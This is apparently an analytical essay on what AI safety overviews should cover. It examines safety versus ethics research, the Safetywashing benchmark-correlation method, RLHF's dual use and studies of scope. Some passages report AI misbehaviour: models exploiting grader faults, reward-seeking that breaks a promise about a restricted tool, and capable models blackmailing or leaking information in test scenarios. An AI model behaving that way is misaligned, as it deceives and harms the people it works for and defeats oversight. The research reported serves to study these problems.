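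The readers also differ. Someone choosing a project on deceptive models gains little from a survey of credit scoring, and most of the Shallow Review is of no use to a lending regulator. Ethics also has its own literature, including 1,775 papers published since 2018 at its two main conferences, AIES and FAccT. A small team of non-specialists would be unlikely to cover those papers well.

Superficial inclusion could make matters worse. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn about "compartmentalized coexistence", in which two groups share a venue or a report without addressing each other's claims. Either group can then mention the other's concerns to deflect criticism without changing anything. A page on bias in an otherwise unchanged review of alignment research would be an example.

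These are good reasons to cover fairness in separate chapters or reviews, but not to say that it falls outside safety. *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* takes an intermediate position. It acknowledges past conflict between the groups and proposes areas where safety researchers could extend their work.

### The distraction argument

Much of that conflict is about priorities. According to the distraction argument, attention to hypothetical catastrophes draws talent, money and concern away from harms that AI already causes, many of which fall on marginalised groups. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

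Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the argument in two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies frame discussion around the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. The second is that these effects distract people from present harms.

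They judge both premises largely unsupported. ChatGPT is a better explanation for the rise in investment than talk of extinction, and executives had influence long before this debate. California's governor signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. Concern about one risk can also raise concern about others rather than draw attention away from them.

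This reply is stronger against the claim that politicians have abandoned present harms than against the claim that research has lost out. None of the four effects concerns research budgets. Swoboda and colleagues mention that AI ethics organisations have continued to receive funding, but that doesn't show how much they would have received otherwise. They also concede that some distraction is possible. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk.

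*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the US and UK. Participants read five headlines about either existential risks, immediate risks or benefits of AI, while a control group read none. The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing catastrophe, but did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms, which remained higher than their concern about existential risks.

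However, in the second experiment, people who read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. So the distraction argument looks weak as a claim about what the public worries about after reading a few headlines. Hoes and Gilardi did not test whether funders and researchers have neglected present harms, which matters more for an overview that helps people decide what to work on or fund.

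### The scoping argument

Engineers complain that ethics researchers call for "justice" or "inclusivity" without saying what anyone should change in a model or its training. If they are right, an overview of technical work can leave out most ethics research, because it gives engineers little to build or test.

*Bias in the Machine?* criticizes the demand for a technical fix as "solutionism", the writer Evgeny Morozov's term, and argues that bias arises from institutions as well as software. If so, part of the work on bias is not technical.

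A lot of fairness research is already technical. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's ethics papers include mathematical work on the trade-off between fairness and accuracy, methods for detecting bias, and analyses of how models represent information. These give an engineer at least as much to act on as a theorem about self-modifying agents. Applied consistently, the scoping argument would include debiasing methods but exclude critiques of institutional power and some philosophical work on alignment. It therefore supports separating technical from non-technical research within both fields.

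### Measuring the divide

Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller tried to measure how far apart AI safety and AI ethics research are. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, they collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, including the main machine learning and language-processing conferences and three devoted to ethics or trustworthy AI. They kept the 11,831 papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. They then used a language model to filter out papers that weren't mainly about either field, leaving 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

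The keywords also determined each paper's label. A paper's score is the number of safety keywords it matches divided by its total number of matches. Papers that scored 1 were labelled pure safety (44.6%), those that scored 0 pure ethics (45.9%), and the rest mixed (9.5%). Roytburg and Miller scored authors by combining the scores of their papers. They then dropped everyone with only one paper and linked any two of the remaining 4,564 people who had written a paper together.

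They report that 83.1% of the links join people in the same field. The figure is 73.5% for safety researchers alone and 68.2% for ethics researchers alone. To check whether such results could have arisen by chance, they compared the real network with two kinds of artificial network. One kept every link but shuffled the safety and ethics labels among the authors. The other kept each author's number of links but changed whom the links led to. The share of same-field links was significantly higher in the real network than in either kind of artificial network.

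They also looked for the people who connect the fields by finding the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety author and each ethics author, then counting how many of these chains ran through the best-connected authors. The abstract attributes more than 85% of the bridging connections to 5% of *papers*, but the results are about authors.

| Share of safety–ethics chains that pass through | Real network | Labels shuffled | Links rewired |
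|---|---|---|---|
| The best-connected 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| The best-connected 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| The best-connected 5%, after removal of the top 200 authors | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

The table gives little support for Roytburg and Miller's conclusion that contact between the fields depends on a few people and would collapse without them. Shuffling the labels barely changes the 5% figure, so the concentration is mostly due to a few prolific people connecting everyone in a co-authorship network. After 200 leading authors are removed, the top 5% still carry more of the chains than in either artificial network.

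### What the 83.1% means

The in-group figure is harder to interpret, because 51% of the authors in the network are mixed and the paper does not explain how their links are counted. Let *a* be the number of links between two safety authors, *b* the number between two ethics authors, and *c* the number that cross. If the published percentages of 73.5% and 68.2% are *a*/(*a* + *c*) and *b*/(*b* + *c*), then *a* is about 2.77*c* and *b* about 2.14*c*. The in-group share, (*a* + *b*)/(*a* + *b* + *c*), is then 0.831, which is the published figure. The same method reproduces the other rows of results, to within rounding. So the calculation uses only two groups, with no separate group for mixed authors.

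Leaving out the mixed authors would give an in-group share of 100%, not 83.1%. By the paper's labelling rule, a pure safety author has written only pure safety papers and a pure ethics author only pure ethics papers, so the two can never have written a paper together. Roytburg and Miller must therefore have assigned at least some mixed authors to one side, by a rule they do not state. Their description of the 83.1% as collaboration between people "exclusively focused" on one field can't be right, since about half of these people's work matched keywords from both fields.

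Another problem is that the labels come from the same papers as the links. Writing a safety paper together pushes both people towards a safety label, even if neither cares which field a collaborator belongs to, so the method itself produces some of the in-group share. Shuffling the labels removes both this effect and any real preference, so a comparison with shuffled labels cannot separate the two. A better test would label each author in a pair using only papers the two did not write together.

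With two groups of roughly this size, about half of all links would fall within a group by chance. The real tendency to stay within one's field is probably between that and 83.1%.

The divide looks smaller when measured by distance in the network. Within five steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are connected, compared with 21.5% when the labels are shuffled. The share is 15.0% for ethics–ethics pairs and 23.6% for safety–safety pairs, so ethics researchers are slightly easier to reach from safety than from elsewhere in ethics. Part of the apparent divide arises because safety researchers form a tighter network.

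The keyword lists also build in the boundary that the study is meant to measure. "Explainability" is a safety keyword, so a paper on explaining loan refusals can count towards safety. "AI governance" and "misinformation" are ethics keywords, although many safety researchers work on both. The safety list also includes "testing" and "validation", which could appear in a paper on almost anything, so some papers may be mislabelled. In a check on 225 papers, the keywords wrongly accepted 41.3% of unrelated papers as safety and 56% as ethics. The language model then removed most irrelevant papers, but the labels still depended on the keywords.

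### A second test, with preprints

Roytburg and Miller excluded preprints because they aren't peer-reviewed and to avoid counting papers twice. Many safety researchers publish mainly preprints, so the gap might look different if they were included. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's safety collection combines peer-reviewed papers with preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, and their ethics collection consists of everything published at AIES and FAccT. A language model scored each paper on how seriously it engaged with the other field and how far it combined the concerns of both.

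The study classed 95.4% of the papers as disengaged. About 60% of safety papers and 75% of ethics papers never mentioned the other field. Only 59 papers achieved what the study calls critical bridging, in which researchers address disagreements and work on a common problem. Few papers rejected the other field's framing outright, though ethics papers did so over four times as often as safety papers (1.48% versus 0.34%).

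So the divide persists when preprints are included. But "disengaged" is a misleading word for many of these papers, because someone improving a method for detecting unusual inputs has no particular reason to discuss how safety relates to ethics. The scores are also somewhat uncertain. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers by hand, their initial agreement with the model was only moderate for engagement and lower for integration. Agreement became substantial after they read the model's explanations and revised some of their own scores.

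Their most useful result for reviewers is that the two fields' topics overlap. They sorted the papers using separate lists of risks and remedies for each field. Even for disengaged safety papers, 28% of the assigned categories came from the ethics lists, and for disengaged ethics papers, 17% came from the safety lists. Researchers evidently study related problems without discussing each other's work, so a search like Arb Research's will tend to miss related work on the ethics side.

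### Governments draw the same line

Official definitions of safety used to be wider. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights dealt with discrimination and bias under its principle of "Safe and Effective Systems" (Wang, 2024, *Contesting AI Safety*). In November 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris called for attention to the "full spectrum" of AI risk, including threats both to humanity and to vulnerable groups. In *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, Chen (2023) noted that many people welcomed this mention of current harms, but worried that the speech still tied policy to the idea of "safe AI".

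On 14 February 2025 the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

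Ministers denied that this was a change of direction. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that the institute's work would stay the same, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. Ten days later, Kyle added in a written statement (*AI Security Institute*, UK Parliament, 2025) that other parts of the department dealt with bias, for example through the Fairness Innovation Challenge programme. Yet Fearnley and Habli found that the institute had earlier listed biased outputs among the properties relevant to safety. Bias may never have been central to the institute's work, but the announcement explicitly excluded it. Critics in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* included Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI.

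In June 2025 the US Department of Commerce renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

The UK institute draws the boundary differently from technical overviews. Arb's scope rule excludes misuse, while the institute set up a new team for criminal misuse. Kyle's statement also mentioned that models themselves could become dangerous, so the institute's remit still includes loss of control. Neither Arb's scope nor the institute's includes bias.

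The UK has kept this emphasis in 2026. In October, the AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre helped to issue the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in advanced models before release, and say that ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help. The UK's choice of scope may therefore influence what other governments study. However, in October the institute's website also featured a large study of how chatbots persuade people, which is close to the misinformation and political polarisation that Roytburg and Miller count as ethics.

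## Does work that also makes AI more capable count?

Reviewers who leave out fairness research usually do so because of the harms it addresses. Few people deny that work on RLHF and robustness can prevent harm, but it raises a different problem because it also makes AI more useful. Companies therefore have commercial reasons to do this work, and some safety researchers fear that it will lead to dangerous systems sooner.

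RLHF can make a model both safer and more capable, because a rater may prefer an answer for refusing to explain how to build a bomb or for being clearer and more accurate, and the training rewards both. Robustness work can also do both, since a more reliable road-sign reader prevents crashes and helps make a self-driving car good enough to sell.

### Would ordinary research solve the problem anyway?

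An early test appeared in an annual review for donors on the Effective Altruism Forum in the late 2010s. The reviewer wanted donations to make a difference, so problems that others would solve anyway were a poor choice. The 2018 edition contrasted two approaches. One is to make current machine learning systems safer and hope that the solutions carry over to advanced AI. The other is to work on problems that superintelligent systems would raise and that ordinary machine learning research would not solve or make irrelevant as a side effect. The reviewer was unsure how to weigh the two.

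The same review applied a commercial version of the test to self-driving cars. It argued that private companies would solve the safety problem by themselves, because accidents would be local and manufacturers had strong reasons to prevent them.

This test works well for a donor deciding what to fund, but poorly for deciding what counts as AI safety. Brakes are a safety feature even though every car manufacturer fits them. An overview that dropped each problem once companies took it up would also leave out the field's successes. The test also depends on forecasting what companies will work on. Such a forecast can be wrong about timing even when it is right about the outcome, and the history of RLHF shows how hard it is to make.

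### The dispute over RLHF

Paul Christiano's *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* defended the decision to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. The post appeared in January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT. Training on human ratings has long been routine, but the arguments over developing it apply to any safety technique that turns into a product.

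Before 2017, most of the machine learning researchers Christiano spoke to thought that training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical. Christiano thought it was the simplest plausible route to alignment. He expected simple versions to fail eventually, for example when people could no longer evaluate the consequences of a model's actions, but researchers could learn more about those failures by building such systems than by arguing about them. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate in front of a human judge, needed the same technical ingredients.

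Critics said that RLHF made AI more profitable and so hastened dangerous capabilities. Christiano replied that RLHF had mattered little commercially, since training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that companies would have adopted it once it did matter. Christiano also argued that holding it back would have led people to underestimate what AI could do, and that capabilities would then have caught up more abruptly. Christiano's "wild guess" was that their own work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

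In the comments under *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, one critic credited most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF and put its effect at about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Christiano thought it mattered more that ChatGPT was easy to use and that the public hadn't noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3. The two came closer to agreeing when the critic put total AI investment at $200–500 billion, which made $10 billion an increase of 2–5%. Christiano accepted that, and guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks. The critic still thought this money would do more damage than most AI investment, because more of it would go directly towards AGI.

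Neither side had good evidence about RLHF itself. OpenAI had released one model trained by imitating highly rated outputs and a successor trained with RLHF, but other commenters pointed out that the successor might also have had different data, so comparing the two might not show the effect of RLHF. The critic later cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, as an example of a chatbot made without RLHF, and called it "economically unviable". That argument relied on another person's guess about how Microsoft had trained Sydney.

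Another commenter argued that if companies would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work made no difference, and if they wouldn't have, it did harm by advancing capabilities. Christiano answered that doing things sooner matters, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. This is right, but if RLHF arrived early, so did both the better products and the chance to do safety research that builds on it. The early start was worth having only if researchers could use the extra time. Christiano conceded that the most compelling argument against the work's impact was that most follow-up research had not worked well with GPT-3 and seemed to have started working only later.

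A reviewer can't settle questions like these for each paper, so net impact is an impractical rule for deciding what to include. Christiano suggested a more usable rule, under which research on RLHF counts as alignment research only if there is an argument that it addresses an important failure. A paper on training models to answer correctly where human raters can't judge the answer would qualify, but one that made chatbots' summaries more pleasant to read probably would not.

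### Measuring the overlap

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) wanted to replace such arguments with measurement. They start from differential safety progress, meaning technical improvements that raise a system's safety disproportionately compared with its other properties. Suppose a company trains a larger model and it scores higher on a "safety" test. If nearly every larger model does better on that test, the company has made a more capable model, and advertising the score as a safety achievement is what they call safetywashing.

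Their method measures how closely scores on a safety test follow general ability across many models:

1. They collect the scores of *m* models on *b* tests of capability, such as mathematics and general knowledge, in a matrix *B* with one row per model and one column per test. They rescale each column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no test counts more because of its units.
2. They find the first principal component of *B*, which is the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most. A model's capabilities score is its row of *B* multiplied by these weights and added up.
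3. They rank the models by capabilities score and again by each safety test, reversing tests where necessary so that a higher score always means safer. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings is the test's *capabilities correlation*. Without ties, it equals 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models.

Here is an invented example with five models, two capability tests and two safety tests.

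| Model | Maths | Knowledge | Capabilities score | Truthfulness | Jailbreak resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 45 | −1.67 | 35 | 50 |
| B | 40 | 40 | −1.39 | 30 | 80 |
| C | 50 | 60 | 0.00 | 50 | 40 |
| D | 60 | 75 | 1.17 | 65 | 70 |
| E | 70 | 80 | 1.89 | 60 | 60 |

Because there are only two capability tests and their scores rise together, the first principal component weights them equally, at 0.707 each. Model D is 0.707 standard deviations above the mean in maths and 0.949 above it in knowledge, so its capabilities score is 0.707 × (0.707 + 0.949) = 1.17. From lowest to highest, the models rank A, B, C, D, E on capability and B, A, C, E, D on truthfulness. Four models' ranks differ by one place, so Σ*d*² = 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8, or 80%. For jailbreak resistance, the order is C, A, E, D, B, which gives Σ*d*² = 18 and a correlation of 10%. By this method,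 the truthfulness test mostly measures capability and the jailbreak test measures something else.

Five models are too few for a real study, because 8 of the 120 possible orders would give a correlation of at least 80%, so a result that strong would occur by chance about 7% of the time. Ren and colleagues used 26 chat models and 12 capability tests. They separately analyzed 27 base models, which have been trained to predict text but not further trained as assistants.

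### What the correlations were

The table gives the main results for chat models, along with two tests of image classifiers. The classifier tests use accuracy on the standard ImageNet collection in place of the capabilities score. A negative figure means more capable models did worse on safety.

| Area | Test | Capabilities correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Human preferences | MT-Bench: 80 conversations, graded by a language model | 78.7% |
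| | Chatbot Arena: users vote between two anonymous models | 62.1% |
| Ethics | ETHICS: recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| | MACHIAVELLI: conduct in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| | Sycophancy: repeating the answer a user prefers | −66.8% |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA: avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI that outperforms its supervisors) | GPQA: graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
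| | QuALITY: questions about long texts | 88.8% |
| Bias | BBQ, ambiguous questions | −37.3% |
| | CrowS-Pairs: stereotypes | 28.5% |
| | Discrim-Eval: decisions such as loan approvals | 33.2% |
| Calibration | Brier score | 95.5% |
| | Root mean squared calibration error | 20.1% |
| Robustness | ANLI: language puzzles chosen to fool older models | 81.5% |
| | Three sets of jailbreaks | −28.4% to −42.8% |
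| | ImageNet-A: naturally confusing photographs | 97.9% |
| | Small deliberate changes to pixels | −41.8% |
| Misuse | Knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber attacks | −81.1% to −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues call anything below 40% low. For comparison, the maths sections of two American college admission tests correlate at 81.5%, and their capability tests correlate with each other at 67.5% on average. The 67.5% figure makes the safety tests look more like capability tests than they are, because it comes from comparing single tests with each other, whereas the table compares each test with a composite of twelve. The composite accounts for 70.8% of the variance in the capability tests, which implies that a typical one correlates with it at about 84%, the square root of 0.708. MT-Bench comes close to that, but Chatbot Arena correlates at only 62.1%. Squaring that figure suggests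 that capability accounts for about 39% of the variation in Chatbot Arena's rankings, so the claim that alignment tests "largely" measure capability holds only for MT-Bench.

The robustness results are the most useful for reviewers because they differ within a single research area. Resistance to older language attacks rises with capability, while resistance to jailbreaks falls slightly. One can argue that robustness is distinct from capability, since it concerns rare cases rather than average performance, or that it is the same thing, since cars that can't handle unusual conditions can't drive. Both arguments sound reasonable, but neither predicts this difference. The older attacks targeted models that are now obsolete, and Ren and colleagues say these tests may once have measured something distinct from capability, so a test can stop being a safety test in this sense even if nobody changes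 it.

Some measures of calibration also reflect accuracy, while others don't. A calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. The Brier score adds the squared calibration error to a second term, the average of *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance that the model is right at a given level of confidence. A model that always reports 50% confidence and is right half the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that always reports 90% and is right 90% of the time. Their second terms are 0.25 and 0.09, so the more accurate model gets the lower, and therefore better, Brier score. The Brier score can still be a fair way to compare two calibration methods applied to the same model, but across different models it mostly measures accuracy.

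### The definition that follows

Based on this work, Ren and colleagues define AI safety in machine learning as "clearly delineated research goals that are empirically separable from generic capabilities advancements". This definition includes work on jailbreaks, sycophancy, most of the bias they tested and the suppression of weapons knowledge. It excludes preference alignment, truthfulness and scalable oversight, at least as researchers tested them in 2024. The Shallow Review does nearly the opposite, including iterative alignment but mostly leaving out bias and, by its stated rule, misuse.

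MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena measure how well RLHF trains models to please users, and their scores correlate highly with general capabilities, but the correlation is low for jailbreak tests, which measure how well RLHF teaches models to refuse.

Many topics can't be classified this way. Ren and colleagues left out transparency, anomaly detection and trojans (hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model) because they had no well-established benchmarks. Agent foundations research often has no model to score. An overview that included only work shown to be separable from capability would leave out most interpretability and theory because tests are lacking, not because of anything known about the research.

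The misuse results show that the definition combines two ideas, resistance to safetywashing and empirical separability from capability. A company can't safetywash with a test on which better models do worse, so a strongly negative correlation is reassuring about safetywashing. But a correlation of −87.5% also means that scores fall very consistently as capability rises, as expected from a knowledge test with the score reversed, so the property isn't empirically separable from capability. If the definition required separability in the ordinary statistical sense, misuse and sycophancy would fail it along with truthfulness. It would be better to use the donor's test of whether the problem gets worse, or at least persists, as models improve, and there is now some data for it.

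### What a correlation can't decide

A capabilities correlation describes a benchmark across a group of models, while an overview has to judge research projects. In the invented table, suppose a team retrains model C so that its truthfulness rises from 50 to 70 and its other scores stay the same. The team has made differential progress, even though the benchmark had an 80% correlation. Replacing the old version of C with the new one in the table lowers the correlation to 50%. A high correlation may therefore mean only that nobody has yet applied an effective method to the models in the sample.

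A good safety method may also raise both scores. Truthfulness rises by 15 points from C to D, along with capability. A method that gave C all of D's capability and a truthfulness score of 80 would beat that trend by 15 points. This gain would count under Ren and colleagues' own idea of differential progress, but a reviewer who excluded every project that made models more capable would miss it.

The obvious remedy is to compare the same model with and without the new method. Ren and colleagues consider this norm too weak because, they say, early work on robustness to corrupted images used measures that controlled for capability, and later researchers drifted away from them. This history is a good reason to design benchmarks that are hard to misuse, but the problem is smaller for a reviewer, who can check whether a paper includes the comparison.

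A high correlation also doesn't show that ordinary progress will solve a problem. It depends only on rank, so five models with truthfulness scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 out of 100 could have a perfect correlation with capability while all being unusable. Ren and colleagues partly allow for this by also looking at how steeply safety scores rise with capability. The correlation could also arise because developers put more safety training into their most capable chat models. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because correlations for base models were lower but still substantial, at 64.2% for MT-Bench and 69.7% for TruthfulQA.

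Ren and colleagues also describe "safety by association", in which research counts as safety work because a safety team or a well-known safety researcher produced it. Arb's search for the Shallow Review could have this problem because it gathered papers partly by author.

### Later tests of the benchmarks

*Safetywashing* tested models from 2024 or earlier. No one seems to have published a repeat of its tests on current models, but two studies from 2026 bear on how far its results can be trusted.

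In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined four safety benchmarks for AI agents, using up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. In one of them, R-Judge, a model reads records of agents' actions and says which are unsafe. Models' headline scores on R-Judge had a correlation of 0.76 with their scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, but the correlation was only 0.16 for specificity, the share of safe records that a model correctly calls safe. So the same benchmark can pass or fail Ren and colleagues' 40% threshold depending on which score is used. The headline score is also flawed because a program that answers "unsafe" every time would get 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results.

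The correlations also changed as the sample grew. The one for specificity fell from 0.85 with the first nine models to 0.16 with 20. The correlation between R-Judge and AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks, was −0.64 with seven models, which suggested a trade-off, but 0.02 with 18. When the team drew random groups of seven from those 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Ren and colleagues had a larger sample of 26 models, but several came from the same families, and a sample that size still leaves room for error, especially near the threshold.

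One result supports the earlier finding that some harmful tendencies grow with capability. In fictional scenarios, more capable models were more likely to blackmail or leak information (the correlation between capability and avoiding these behaviors was −0.44).

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 17 capability benchmarks and 39 safety benchmarks. Capability tests of supposedly different abilities often correlated as strongly as tests of the same ability, which supports using a single capabilities score. But safety tests of the same concept often correlated only weakly. That undermines conclusions about whole areas, such as "bias is distinct from capability", because a different choice of three bias tests might have produced a different answer.

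Desai and colleagues also found that accuracy on BBQ, a set of questions about social groups, correlates more closely with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. Ren and colleagues gave a similar warning in 2024, when the unambiguous half of BBQ had a capabilities correlation of 76.8% and developers were already reporting scores on it as a safety result. The warning seems to have had little effect, since BBQ accuracy is often the only bias benchmark reported in recent commercial releases.

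### Research on ordinary training

All of these tests depend on safety work and capability work being separate activities that sometimes overlap. Some recent research doesn't fit this division because it is about the ordinary training that makes models more capable.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to pursue whatever it believes its grader rewards, rather than what its developers intended. Telling a model what the grader rewards is unreliable, because models may not believe claims in a prompt. The team instead trained two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards a certain coding style and another authority, such as the user, prefers the opposite. The other copy's documents reverse the two preferences. The "grader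 gap" is the difference between the copies in how often they use that style, so a large gap means the model tends to follow the grader's preference over the other authority's.

They applied this to several stages of a capabilities-focused training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during the run, while the gaps between other authorities stayed small. The late version's honesty also depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. In one test, the model had to promise not to use a restricted tool and then needed that tool to finish its task. To check the method, the team measured a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to exploit faults in its grading. Its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

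By the donor's test this is clearly safety research, since on this evidence more of the same training makes the problem worse. The problem also limits how much safety benchmarks can show, because a model that produces whatever its grader rewards may score well on them for the wrong reason. Yet a company that cared only about sales would want the same findings, because customers don't want code that passes its tests by cheating.

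The result may not hold for other models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this type of training, and did not find the effect. This was one person's project on a training course, and Olmo's training may differ from o3's in important ways. Still, the failed replication suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seeking. Outsiders can't check the original result on o3.

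A more theoretical line of work tries to explain when such traits spread. The toy model in *Physics of RL* suggests that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, gives a mathematical framework for how training pressures make a trait more or less common. Apollo became known for testing whether models scheme against their developers, but it had already announced in *Apollo Update May 2026* that such tests were now its second priority. Its main aim is to learn how trends in training will shape future models, which tests of current models can't show.

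Model developers do similar work for their own purposes. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how a model's developers predicted which behaviours reinforcement learning would amplify. Under their training method, each batch reinforces a behaviour in proportion to π × *Ā*, where π is the share of the model's attempts that show the behaviour and *Ā* is how much better than average those attempts score. A behaviour that appears in 10% of attempts and scores 0.5 above average is therefore reinforced as much as one that appears in 50% of attempts and scores 0.1 above average, so a rare bad habit can spread if the grader happens to reward it strongly. The developers compared their predictions with the results of 318 training runs.

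An overview compiled by searching only safety organisations' work would include Apollo's framework but probably miss the Beam report, even though both are about how reinforcement learning spreads behaviour through a model.

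## What does a peer-review-only rule leave out?

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) concentrated on peer-reviewed papers. They were responding to the view that AI safety is mainly about existential risk, and they found a large body of practical work on the faults of current systems. However, much of the writing on existential risk appears on forums they did not search, so their choice of sources may explain part of this finding.

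### How they chose 383 papers

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched Web of Science and Scopus, two databases that index journals and conference proceedings from many disciplines. To match, a paper needed three kinds of term in its title, abstract or author keywords:

1. a term for AI, such as "artificial intelligence", "frontier AI" or "reinforcement learning"
2. a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align"
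3. a word connected with some stage in the life of an AI system, from design to decommissioning.

The third group includes "model", "system" and words beginning with "data" or "train". Almost every machine learning abstract contains at least one of these, so selection depended almost entirely on the first two groups.

The final search, on 1 November 2023, produced 2,666 papers after duplicates were removed. "Robust" is so common in machine learning that one would expect tens of thousands of matches, and Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh do not mention a further filter.

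They also wanted to include important work that had not been peer reviewed, so they followed citations from 11 influential papers and found another 117. This is why they call their review "primarily" peer-reviewed. They then screened titles and abstracts, followed by full texts, and dropped papers that were not mainly about AI, papers whose stated motivation did not include a clear need for safe AI, and papers too specific to one application to offer wider lessons. For example, a study of robust crop classification from satellite images would match the search terms but should fail the second criterion and probably the third. They kept 383 of the 2,783 candidates, or about 14%.

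### What they found

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted the papers by the risks they address.

| Risk | Papers | Published percentage | Percentage of the 383 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise and outliers in data | 110 | 23.2% | 28.7% |
| Lack of monitoring, including models that nobody can interpret | 72 | 15.2% | 18.8% |
| Misspecified systems, such as those built to the wrong requirements | 66 | 13.9% | 17.2% |
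| Lack of control, including goals that conflict with human preferences | 57 | 12.0% | 14.9% |
| Unsafe exploration by systems that learn through trial and error | 54 | 11.4% | 14.1% |
| Adversarial attacks | 49 | 10.3% | 12.8% |
| Conditions that change over time | 47 | 9.9% | 12.3% |
| Undesirable behaviour, such as resisting correction | 20 | 4.2% | 5.2% |

The published percentages are shares of the 475 risk labels, although they are presented as shares of the selected papers. There are more labels than papers because some papers address more than one risk. The last column gives the shares of papers, which add up to 124%.

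The review's chart of growth also seems to count some papers more than once. Its yearly figures rise from 12 in 2015 to 117 in 2023 and add up to 441, which is more than the number of papers in the review. The growth is too large for double counting to explain all of it, but some of it could come from papers that address several risks at once.

Each paper also received a single category for its method, and these counts do add up to 383. The largest groups are new algorithms tested on data (115 papers) and work on simulated agents (86). Another 58 offer theoretical algorithms or frameworks, and 15 are purely philosophical. Only seven test physical systems such as robots in the real world.

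### Does the conclusion follow?

Kasirzadeh presented the results to policymakers in a 2025 article for Tech Policy Press, which says that roughly two-thirds of the papers propose or test concrete ways of reducing risk and only a very small fraction deal explicitly with extinction. The first figure is fair, since 67% of the sample is practical if one counts tested algorithms, simulated agents, frameworks for analysing systems and real-world tests.

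It is difficult to generalize from the sample to the field because the search terms favored some topics. In statistics, a method is "robust" if a few bad data points don't change its results much, so a search for "robust" will find many papers on noise and outliers. These were the largest category in the review. The stem "align" probably had a similar effect. Research on domain adaptation, which means adapting a model from one kind of data to another, often describes aligning the two datasets, and this topic is prominent in the review. The search had no terms for deception, power-seeking or interpretability, so it could find papers on these topics only if they also used one of the three stems.

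Screening should have removed papers about robustness in only the statistical sense, since each paper had to give safety as a motivation. It is hard to tell how strictly Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh applied this test. One of the four clusters they found in the papers' vocabulary covers classification methods such as support vector machines and random forests, and its main concerns include accuracy and resistance to outliers. They see a parallel between this work and reliability engineering, but people who had never heard of AI safety would have wanted most of these improvements.

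The count of 20 papers on undesirable behaviour is also a poor measure of research on catastrophe. Only some of the 20 discuss existential risk directly, but the category for lack of control includes papers on agents that seize control of their own reward signal and on trained systems that develop their own goals, which are both standard topics for people worried about extinction. The labels describe technical problems, so they can't show why a researcher chose to work on them.

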